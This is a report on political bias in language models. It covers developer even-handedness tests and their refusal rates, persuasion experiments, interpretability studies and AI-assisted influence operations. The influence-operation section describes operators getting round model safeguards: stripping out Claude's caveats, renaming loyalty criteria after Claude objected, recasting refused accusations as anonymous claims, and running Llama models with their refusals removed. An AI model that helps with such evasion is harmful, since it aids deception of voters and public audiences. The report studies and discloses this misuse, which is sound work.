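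The Oversight Board tested the models through cloud services rather than chatbot apps, with a standing instruction to follow the user's instructions exactly. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) attributed the refusals to "Anthropic's chatbot", but someone using the Claude app might get different results because it has much longer standing instructions. Anthropic has also released newer models since the test.

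Because the Board used only English, it could compare countries without also changing the language, but its results don't show how the models would respond in Thai or Turkish. A request in Thai suggests that the user is in Thailand and would face legal risk, so a cautious model might refuse more often. It might instead comply more often if its safety training was mostly in English.

### What developers test

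Developers' own tests mostly compare opposing sides within American politics. In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. Each model's even-handedness score is the share of pairs in which it gave both sides help of similar depth and quality.

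Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. The small differences among the top four mean little, especially because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual standing instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic found that such instructions can change the score appreciably.

The models ranked differently on refusals than on hedging. Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of responses, more than any other model, but it also refused 5 per cent of requests, while Grok refused almost none. Llama refused 9 per cent. Even if Llama never refused both requests in a pair, its refusals would affect at most 18 per cent of its pairs, and it treated 34 per cent unevenly. Much of its unevenness must therefore come from differences in the quality of what it wrote.

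The grader was one of Anthropic's own models, but GPT-5 agreed with it on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for two human graders in a similar test. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two AI graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed when one response looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The Oversight Board would have counted such a response as a refusal, so how these responses are classified can change which models look biased.

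Two of Anthropic's training goals can also conflict. The company wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, but it has trained Claude not to write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. A request for a persuasive essay could fall under either goal. If a model more readily treats one side's essay as propaganda, or does so more readily in one language, its refusals will be biased even though both goals are neutral.

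Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the test with newer models. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. Without standing instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent on even-handedness, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5, and its refusal rate was 2.1 per cent, down from 5.1. The improvement came on requests for humorous stories that argue a position and requests to convince the user of one.

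Mythos 5 had therefore been less even-handed in the kind of writing this report covers, and averaging over many tasks had partly hidden this. If those two kinds of request are two of nine equally weighted tasks, their scores must have risen by about 15 points on average to raise the overall score by 3.4.

Neither test shows how even-handed Claude is across languages. The 2025 test concentrated on American politics and didn't assess other countries, and the 2026 test used the same set of pairs. Anthropic reports some results in the same document, such as those on child safety, for "all tested languages", but doesn't say which languages it tested for political even-handedness.

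OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions in American English. Each of 100 topics has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A GPT-5 model grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as its own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

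The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models. Bias rose when the question was emotionally charged, and charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. Comparing answers to two translations of a question could therefore be misleading if one translation is more emotionally charged.

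This test measures a model's default behavior much more than its response to an instruction, because one-sided coverage counts as a fault only if the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer. A model could score well on it and still write a much better essay for one side than for the other.

OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that the main kinds of bias were consistent across regions in early results, and takes this as a sign that the method works globally. Even if models make the same five kinds of error in Arabic and English, they could make them more often in Arabic, or in favour of a different side.

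OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but most people don't ask it about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75 per cent of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's figure would imply bias in fewer than about 0.2 per cent of political responses. That is still low, but it describes ordinary use and may not apply to someone who orders hundreds of campaign comments.

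### Does one side's case persuade better?

A grader can rate two essays as equally good even when readers find one much more convincing, so measuring persuasion requires an experiment with people. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues, reports such experiments. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The participants were 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 presidential election.

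In the United States, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 2 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, models moved voters who had opposed their candidate by about 10 points. These effects are larger than the ones researchers usually find for political video advertisements, but the participants had agreed to hold a conversation, and a comment that someone scrolls past would presumably have a smaller effect.

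The American difference doesn't show that the models argued better for the left, because Trump was already a former president and people's opinions of him may have been harder to change. The accuracy results are more consistent, since in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the right-wing candidate than for the other one.

The gap might come from the training text, since earlier studies found that people on the right share more inaccurate material on social media. It might also come from the candidates' own campaigns, since a model arguing for a candidate will tend to repeat that candidate's claims. The experiments can't separate these two explanations because they included only one right-wing candidate in each country. A fact-checking procedure that leaned left would also produce the gap, so the choice of checkers matters as much here as the choice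 of judges does in stance classification.

Persuasion and accuracy can also conflict whichever side a model takes. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had 19 models talk with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

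Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had much less effect. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and in the Polish election experiment, models became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

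An instruction to be as convincing as possible may add errors to texts on both sides of an issue. If a researcher asks a model to "explain" one position and "win people over" to the other, the second text could contain more errors because of the difference in wording, regardless of its politics.

There is very little evidence on persuasion in languages other than English. The Polish experiment shows that models can change voters' minds outside the English-speaking world, but it didn't compare Polish with English. Language probably doesn't explain why the effects were larger in Poland than in the United States, because the effects in Canada, where most people speak English, were about as large as those in Poland. Americans may have had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris. The studies of Swedish and of 16 languages described earlier cover many more texts, but they didn't measure whether those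 texts changed anyone's mind.

To test this directly, researchers would recruit bilingual people and randomly assign each of them a language and a text for or against a policy. A model would write every text in its assigned language, using matched instructions about the same policy in the same country. The researchers would then compare how much the texts on each side changed readers' views in each language, and how many false claims each text contained.

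## How influence operations set the leaning for each audience

The operator of an influence operation chooses which side a model argues for, as researchers do in persuasion experiments, and can choose a different side for each audience. Most public information about how operators instruct models comes from the models' developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, run by governments, state media, advertising and technology firms, political activists and an exiled opposition movement.

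### From a source story to a byline

An operation usually works from talking points or an existing news story. In Kenya, one person gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked for batches of 50 tweets. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic concluded that this person had decided on the political message before using Claude, which added volume and an everyday tone.

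The model then rewrites the material for a particular country and side. Many operators keep their instructions in a file that the software loads every time. People working for the media of the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group, kept shared lists of approved sources and banned words. Their output, mostly in Persian, replaced the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". Instructions this detailed set both the vocabulary and the stance, so the model's default leaning has little effect on the output.

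Finally, the operator publishes the text under an invented identity, such as a reporter, a local newspaper or an ordinary citizen. An operation that Anthropic links to United Arab Emirates (UAE) officials instead wrote testimony for two real people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The operator specified that neither speech should mention the UAE, which was a party to the conflict the speeches were about.

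The operator therefore chooses the subject, the side, the audience and the supposed author. The model's default can still show in its arguments, refusals and caveats, but readers may never see these. In one Russian state-media case, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. In a case in the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead. Counting hedges in the published articles would measure the operator's editing as well as the model's behaviour.

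### The LKM Company network

The clearest case of an operator varying the politics by audience is a network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network had about 70 invented news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other fake X accounts that commented on and shared the articles. The operator registered the sites' addresses from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but they all shared infrastructure, which let investigators connect them to a single Claude account.

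The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. It targeted readers on six continents, particularly in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work. Every request specified the same output format, the permitted length and three or four links to other articles on the site, so software could publish the results automatically. The articles carried the names of reporters who didn't exist.

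Anthropic found three ways in which the network changed the politics of a story:

- It rewrote the same source story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. A report on a new border law, for example, could become a story about restored order on one site and about separated families on another.
- It added a political angle to stories that had none.
- It moved stories into unrelated regions without their original context.

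The opposite rewrites are the strongest evidence that the leaning came from the operator. A model's default might tilt all its Portuguese articles one way and all its French ones another, but it would not turn one story into both a left-wing and a right-wing article. The added angles are harder to detect, because a study that compared only articles on recognised political issues would miss a story about sport or the weather that the network had made political.

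The network was much more consistent on the DRC. Its 318 articles about the country typically supported the Congolese government's position, especially on mineral deals and tensions with neighbouring Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the two countries within three minutes of each other. The tone varied to suit readers in different regions. The timing was a sign that the sites were coordinated.

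Anthropic describes this as a heavy focus. The 318 articles are only 3.6 per cent of the output, but other evidence supports the description. In the network's first weeks, the vast majority of the fake accounts following its X accounts had ties to the DRC, and the account for its Congolese news page was the most popular in the network. The other 96 per cent of articles may not all have had a political purpose, because they were partly meant to raise the sites' search rankings.

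Anthropic says the network changed sides according to who was paying. The opposite rewrites fit that explanation, but Anthropic couldn't confirm which customers commissioned the Congolese articles. It found no evidence that any government directed them.

Few real people seem to have read the network's articles. Most of those Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement, and the company placed the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, meaning that the articles had spread across the network's own sites and X accounts but no further. The scale runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six, for content with the widest public exposure. Even Congolese journalists had never heard of the operation, according to the headline of Jean Sovon's article on Tolerance.ca, *Anthropic a révélé une opération d'IA dont les journalistes de la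 RDC* (2026).

### Other operations for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to promote different politics for different clients. The operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, all outside the United States. Each client had its own set of narratives, and each account had a persona with a fixed political alignment. The operator used Claude to write replies in the appropriate language and to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore someone else's post, based on the client's political aims.

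These accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, although that figure doesn't show how many people replied or changed their minds. None of the content went viral. The operator mostly promoted moderate views over a long period, so a search for extreme or sensational posts would probably have missed the operation.

Operators can also divide audiences much more finely than by language. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform to target voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to exploit disputes over race, religion and royalty. It ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a news site called Malaysia Pulse. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, as well as fabricated allegations against an opposition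 politician.

Malaysia Pulse also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets as if they were independent Malaysian reporting. A reader might attribute the articles' slant to a Malaysian editor, or to the model that rewrote the site's other articles, when it came from the original outlets.

An operation can produce content with opposite leanings even if it doesn't have clients on opposite sides. Another Claude user, whom Anthropic links to the surveillance company S2T, generated posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas, some of which supported the Iranian government and some of which opposed it. The likely purpose was to win the trust of the government's supporters and opponents so that the company could watch them. Anthropic banned the account at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the personas against real targets.

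### The same line for every audience

Many operators want the same politics everywhere and use a model mainly to adapt it. Anthropic found four Claude accounts that supplied Russian state media:

- A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and social media posts into Russian-language articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. This person also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.
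- A contractor turned Telegram posts into Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español and a supposedly independent channel.
- An employee of a state outlet wrote captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts, using Russian newswires and material from the defence ministry and foreign intelligence service.
- Output from the remaining account went to Sputnik Africa, which posted at least one text exactly as Claude had written it.

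In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created in 2017. The operator told the model to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. Most of the material Anthropic sampled also supported the country's government and attacked its opposition.

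The operator imposed political requirements on its staff as well as on the model. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also drafted criteria for scoring journalists' articles. When Claude pointed out that the criteria rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave them neutral names and kept using them. The station's human-written articles were therefore likely to lean the same way as its AI-written ones.

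These Russian operations supported the government in Bangui and attacked the one in Moldova, but took the same stance toward Russia in both places. A researcher who rated them only on a scale from pro-government to critical could easily mistake a single foreign policy for two unrelated political leanings.

Three Iranian state-aligned institutions used Claude for what their staff called "soft war" or "cognitive warfare". One was the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which works through cultural attachés abroad. A staff member there wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The three institutions produced material in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to cover 20 languages. They made official messages appear to come from foreign writers, independent news sources or ordinary citizens. One of the institutions also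 attributed false claims to American think tanks such as RAND and Brookings.

Anthropic bases its account of the Iranian operations mainly on their planning documents, which all refer to the same state doctrine of propaganda as a religious duty. These documents are good evidence that the institutions intended a consistent political message, but weaker evidence that the Spanish and Persian texts actually matched. Checking that would require comparing the texts.

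The pro-Awami League operation in Bangladesh is a simpler case because it used one language and targeted one audience. The Awami League lost power in the 2024 uprising. One person in the rural district of Gaibandha ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which asked Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, all in Bengali. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 batches. The stories accused the party's opponents, who include the Bangladesh Nationalist Party and the student protest leaders, of being foreign agents or wanting to govern like the Taliban.

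The operator wanted the stories to be simple "so even village people understand", and turned them into videos for supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work. Everything was in Bengali, so we can't infer from the operation's consistency whether the model would have kept the same political leaning in another language.

Outside researchers have also found networks that push the same political line to every audience. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the analysis firm Graphika, describes 11 sites that published AI-written summaries and translations of articles from CGTN, China's state television network, in languages including English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. A French government agency later identified 13 such sites and found that CGTN managed them, according to Domino Theory's *France Identifies Network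 of Fake News Sites Managed by Chinese State Media*. The sites varied in tone and style but took their political leaning from the CGTN articles.

### Chinese prompts for American readers

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The users wrote requests in simplified Chinese and asked for output in English and Chinese.

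For American readers, they wanted short comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They based some of these on a real regional newspaper's report about an electricity auction, and posted the results on X alongside links to legitimate news. For Chinese people living abroad, they used the same accounts to seek insults against dissidents such as Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li". ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

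The language of the prompt was thus a clue to the operator, not the intended reader. A model asked in Chinese for an English comment could draw on its Chinese defaults, its English ones or a mixture. We can't tell which from the earlier experiments, since Amayuelas and colleagues, for instance, had models write in the language of the request. Here the instructions were specific enough that the defaults may not have mattered.

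The comments would also be hard to place on a political scale, because many Americans already worry about electricity prices and data centres, and a comment about either could come from the left or the right. They would not need to mention China. The second group of accounts similarly left out China's leader, explicitly asking for cartoons about American tariffs that showed Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. Its output was more openly hostile to the United States and also included text in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan.

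OpenAI has a stake in this subject, because it depends on data centres and was a target of a related network of X accounts. Even so, it reports that neither campaign had much effect. Most of the posts it found drew little or no visible engagement.

### CopyCop and self-hosted models

An operator who dislikes a company's model can run a different one on private servers, as CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, appears to have done. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the network's sites with support from a Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence. The network set up more than 300 sites in 2025, including 94 aimed at Germany, at least 141 at France and 35 at the United States, and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

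Recorded Future believes that CopyCop writes its articles with "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3, which other people have altered so that they rarely refuse requests. The evidence is circumstantial. Dougan has said that he uses such a model, and during a French television interview his screen showed a program for running models locally. One published article also contained a leftover note from the model giving its knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff of a small Llama 3 model.

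Dougan told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and called for models trained from a Russian perspective. Models usually argue for whichever side they are told to, so his complaint may have been about caveats, weak arguments and refusals. He may also have had a reason to stress the problem, since he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train models on.

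Removing a model's refusals can make it follow instructions more reliably without changing its default political leaning. Retraining it on Russian news could change that default, since Waight and colleagues showed with scripted Chinese articles that further training on state news can do so. An operator would then need to specify the politics less often, and the model's leaning would appear even in articles requested without political instructions.

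Using uncensored models freed CopyCop from a company's rules but gave it less control over the writing. Its sites published the model's notes about rewriting a text and its requests for clearer instructions. Recorded Future thinks that altering a model so that it doesn't refuse requests may also make it worse at following instructions.

CopyCop's sites adopted different local politics, but Recorded Future judges that their main goals throughout were to weaken support for Ukraine and divide the countries that back it. One site posed as a movement for Alberta's independence from Canada, another as a French royalist party and a third as Armenia's Green Party. In the United States, the network claimed that Ukraine was selling American weapons to Mexican drug cartels, which linked Ukraine to American arguments about immigration. A classifier that scored these sites from left to right would probably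 find no common position.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets the main cases side by side. "Consistency" describes whether the operator kept the same political line for different audiences.

| Operator | Languages | Audience | Leaning | Consistency | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company, France | About 20 | Six continents, especially the US, Brazil, France and the DRC | Opposite sides of the same stories; mostly pro-government on the DRC | Varied by audience, steady on the DRC | Category Two |
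| Unnamed commercial service, 2025 | Several | Several countries | Set for each client | Varied by client | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing viral |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Russian, Spanish and English | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience | Pro-Russian | Same line | From about 2,000 views to live broadcast |
| Russian coordinator in Bangui | Not reported | Central African Republic | Pro-Russian, anti-French, pro-government | Same line | Category Four |
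| Three Iranian institutions | Six, with 20 planned | Iran and other countries | In favour of the Iranian state | Same doctrine | Category Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | Bengali | Rural Awami League supporters | For the Awami League | Same line, one language | Category Three |
| Chinese company, data-centre campaign | English and Chinese | Americans and overseas Chinese | Against data centres; against dissidents | Different subjects, apparently one state's interests | No meaningful breakout |
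| China-linked accounts, tariff campaign | English, Italian, Japanese and Chinese | Several countries and Taiwan | Pro-Beijing, anti-American | Same line | Category One |
| CopyCop, Russia | At least six | US, France, Germany, Canada, Armenia and others | Anti-Ukraine, with varied local politics | Same aim | Disputed |

The categories measure how far content spread, not whether it persuaded anyone. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

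Reach seems to depend much more on distribution than on how well the operator tailored the politics. LKM Company's network wrote for opposite sides in about 20 languages and barely found an audience, while the Bangui operation had one message and a radio station. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy similarly concluded that AI had helped earlier operations produce more content faster, but the content remained poor and few real people engaged with it.

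CopyCop is the hardest case to judge. Recorded Future says its fabricated stories regularly attract high engagement, and NewsGuard counted 55.8 million views for five false stories about France published between December 2024 and March 2025. But NewsGuard says France did not yet seem to have a network of fake local news sites at that point, so those views are evidence of the reach of hoaxes on social media, not of the mass-produced articles on the later sites. Of the 35 American sites, 29 had republished only rewritten news and had not yet carried any of CopyCop's own fabrications.

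A more recent Russian operation went further but apparently relied less on AI for its published text. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes accounts that tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America through a false research centre. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the operation in Category Five, the highest rating it had given to an operation it had disrupted. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior.

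Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that an Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report used seven invented Western journalists to place nearly 100 articles. Both operations relied on the credibility of other institutions, as did the International Burke Institute campaign. Paganini (2026) describes that campaign's "sovereignty" index in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

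### What each company can see

These cases are not a representative sample of influence operations. Each company sees only the activity on its own service and reports only what it detects. Anthropic says that it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and that it can't follow an operation itself once the content goes live, so it relies on public sources and other companies after that. It found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about someone returning to OpenAI's service, and the Central African one after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group.

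Early detection also lowers the measured reach. If a company bans an operator before the sites have an audience, the small audience it records shows little about what the operation would have achieved otherwise. Undetected operations may have larger or smaller audiences.

These records include almost no use of self-hosted models. No model company can see requests sent to a copy of Llama on Dougan's servers, and outsiders found evidence of its use mainly through mistakes in the published articles. OpenAI says that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open models running locally, and that it doesn't know why these two groups used ChatGPT instead. The Chinese operators it catches could differ from those it doesn't catch in skill, resources or purpose.

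The selection also affects how consistent an operation's politics appear. Anthropic could see that LKM Company's network wrote for opposite sides because one Claude account served all 70 sites. If the agency had used a separate account for each audience, or a different company's model for each, the companies might have recorded small operations, each with a consistent political line.

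## What the output reveals about a model's ideology or an operator's goals

Anthropic could connect LKM Company's 70 sites because it could see the account behind them, but most readers of such articles have only the text. Text alone is usually weak evidence that the model is left-wing or right-wing, or that whoever published the article wants a particular side to win.

### Four tests for an ideology

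If a model had an ideology, and not just a measured leaning, its stances should stay the same when the question is reworded and be consistent across issues. Its writing should match the views it gives when asked directly, and its positions should be roughly the same in every language.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having an ideology if repeated questioning produces a fairly stable pattern of positions that fits on the scales political scientists use for politicians and voters. This definition requires only a pattern of answers. The researchers make no claim about inner beliefs, just as a political scientist can place a senator from her votes without knowing what she thinks. They also say that a model has no single position, and that its pattern differs for each role and set of instructions. This is a workable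 definition of a political leaning, but it doesn't establish whether anything connects the positions.

The stance in a single answer often changes when the request is reworded. Rewording accounted for much of the variation that Amayuelas and colleagues found, and GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on more than a third of the Political Compass statements. Averages across answers are steadier, and a few stances hardly change. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) changed models' positions on some issues by prompting them differently, but no technique changed their stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. However, a firm stance on Qatar doesn't help predict what a model will write about taxes.

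To test whether models' political positions were consistent across issues, Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions. They placed the models on the same scales as legislators, judges and voters. Models that looked moderate overall often held strongly partisan positions that cancelled out. A model might be to the left of strong Democrats on one subject and to the right of strong Republicans on another.

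Aldahoul and colleagues cite classic research in which fewer than 20 per cent of voters held ideologically consistent views, and most of the models were about as inconsistent as the median voter. But people who notice a contradiction in their views may feel uncomfortable, and their friends or party may object. As Aldahoul and colleagues point out, models face no such pressure, so any consistency they have is a by-product of training.

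The views a model states when asked often differ from those it expresses in writing. The models that Röttger and colleagues tested sometimes agreed with a statement when choosing an option but argued against it in an opinion piece, and Qwen's preference for China shrank when it gave its reasons first. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) argues more generally that a model's measured political bias depends on how it is measured. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses a design that can directly check whether a model's answers match its writing. For each social media post by a politician, researchers ask the model five direct questions about agreement and support, then have it write a reply and a comment. A model with settled views should take the same side all seven times.

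Models' broad political position is fairly stable across languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. All 15 scores were on the economic left and 14 were on the libertarian side, although some models' scores shifted much more between languages than others' did. But Alali and colleagues found that when an issue involves countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the prompt is in. It is hard to see how one set of beliefs about the issue could produce that result.

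Models have some persistent tendencies, the clearest of which is a mild left-libertarian average on questionnaires. But their positions on particular issues vary too much with wording, task and language to count as an ideology in Converse's sense.

### A political direction inside the model

Evidence from inside the models gives more support to the idea that they have an ideology. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a liberal–conservative scale in Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, three small models with about 7 billion parameters each. They prompted each model to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians (the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress). As the model processed each prompt, they recorded the output of every attention head, the components that Gurgurov and colleagues later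 used for steering.

A head's output is a list of numbers. For each head, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. This standard score places American lawmakers between −1 (most liberal) and +1 (most conservative) according to how they vote. The weights of a successful probe define a direction, and moving the head's output along it corresponds to more conservative text one way and more liberal text the other.

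The best probe in each model predicted the scores of politicians left out of the fitting with a rank correlation of about 0.85. The correlation was about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better, which suggests that the models represent the scale in a simple form.

Because the scores are public, the models might have memorised them. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes had picked up something more general than a list of lawmakers.

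The direction also affects what the models write. Kim and colleagues pushed the heads' outputs along it while the models wrote about nine issues, and the texts became more liberal or more conservative as intended. The correlation between the push and the slant was about 0.6 in Llama and 0.4 in the other two models. An ideology should extend to new issues, and the push still worked on two that arose after Llama's training data ended, a nuclear energy law and the 2023 strike by American car workers.

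These models clearly have an organised representation of American politics, but a model needs one to imitate politicians. A political scientist who can predict how any senator will vote has a liberal–conservative scale in her head too, and it doesn't reveal her own views. To show that a model has an ideology, researchers would have to establish that it has a settled place on the scale and that its default positions derive from that place. All three models wrote on the liberal side when nobody steered them, but the prompt made every text begin with "I believe that", so the models had to express an opinion.

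In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a similar direction in Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one random tweet from each party, her probe scored the Republican's tweet as more Republican about 94 per cent of the time. When she asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64 per cent of the time. The difference is partly because the two figures measure different things, and many tweets aren't about politics.

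Tam then changed the strength of this direction while the model completed sentences. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable" when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It still took political positions when Tam removed the direction. It described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care", a conservative view, but also warned that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis, a liberal one. Tam suggests that the rest of the model may lean left, but that would not explain the answer about Medicare for All. The steered model also attributed quotations to real politicians, but Tam could not trace the quotations, so changing a model's slant this way can make it less truthful.

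Both studies concern American politics, where a single left-right axis works unusually well. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can confuse distinct political concepts. Nourji (2026), who extended the method to the European Parliament, calls it an open question whether models represent politics similarly outside the United States.

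### How a tilt can arise by accident

Converse's second test was whether a change in one belief forces changes in others. Researchers can test this in a model by retraining it on one subject and then asking it about others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with market-friendly answers and another on the same questions with left-leaning answers. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. On other topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, the first copy moved right by an average of 0.19 and the second moved left by 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1.

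This looks much like Converse's constraint, and it is better evidence that something connects a model's positions than any questionnaire score. But some of the connections can't be beliefs. When asked to choose between physical directions, the copies trained on right-leaning answers chose options such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original model and 41 per cent for the copies trained on left-leaning answers. These choices don't follow from any economic theory, so the model has evidently learned associations between words as well as between ideas. The political shifts may partly come from these word associations too.

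The experiment also shows how a developer could tilt a model by accident while trying only to make it better at office work or economics. Graham and colleagues trained another copy on 50 questions about hiring, performance reviews and other workplace matters, with answers in the style of a human resources consultant. This copy moved left about 90 per cent as far as the one trained on left-leaning economics. Training on economics answers written to be balanced moved the model to the right.

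The effects may be smaller in practice. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data, the left-leaning economics answers moved the model about half as far, and the right-leaning ones had a clear effect on only two of ten topics. The shifts were also much smaller when measured with opinion-poll questions than with the LLM judge.

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's political answers in no obvious direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained a Qwen model on about 100 examples in which it named a favourite team. One copy learned to prefer teams from the American South and another to prefer teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both gave similar answers that differed from the original model's. The original almost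 always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while both copies occasionally rated it at 1.

Terry suggests that the training may have taught the model to express opinions, which it normally avoids, or just made it less coherent. Some of the model's explanations support the second idea, since one copy that had rated gay marriage at 1 then called marriage equality a basic human right. A researcher who saw only the ratings might have thought someone had trained the model to oppose gay marriage.

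A developer can pass on a political leaning it did not create, as with the state media text that Waight and colleagues traced. To show that a developer intended a leaning, an investigator needs evidence such as written rules, instructions to raters or internal messages. A filter that blocks particular political subjects is also good evidence, because someone had to choose the subjects.

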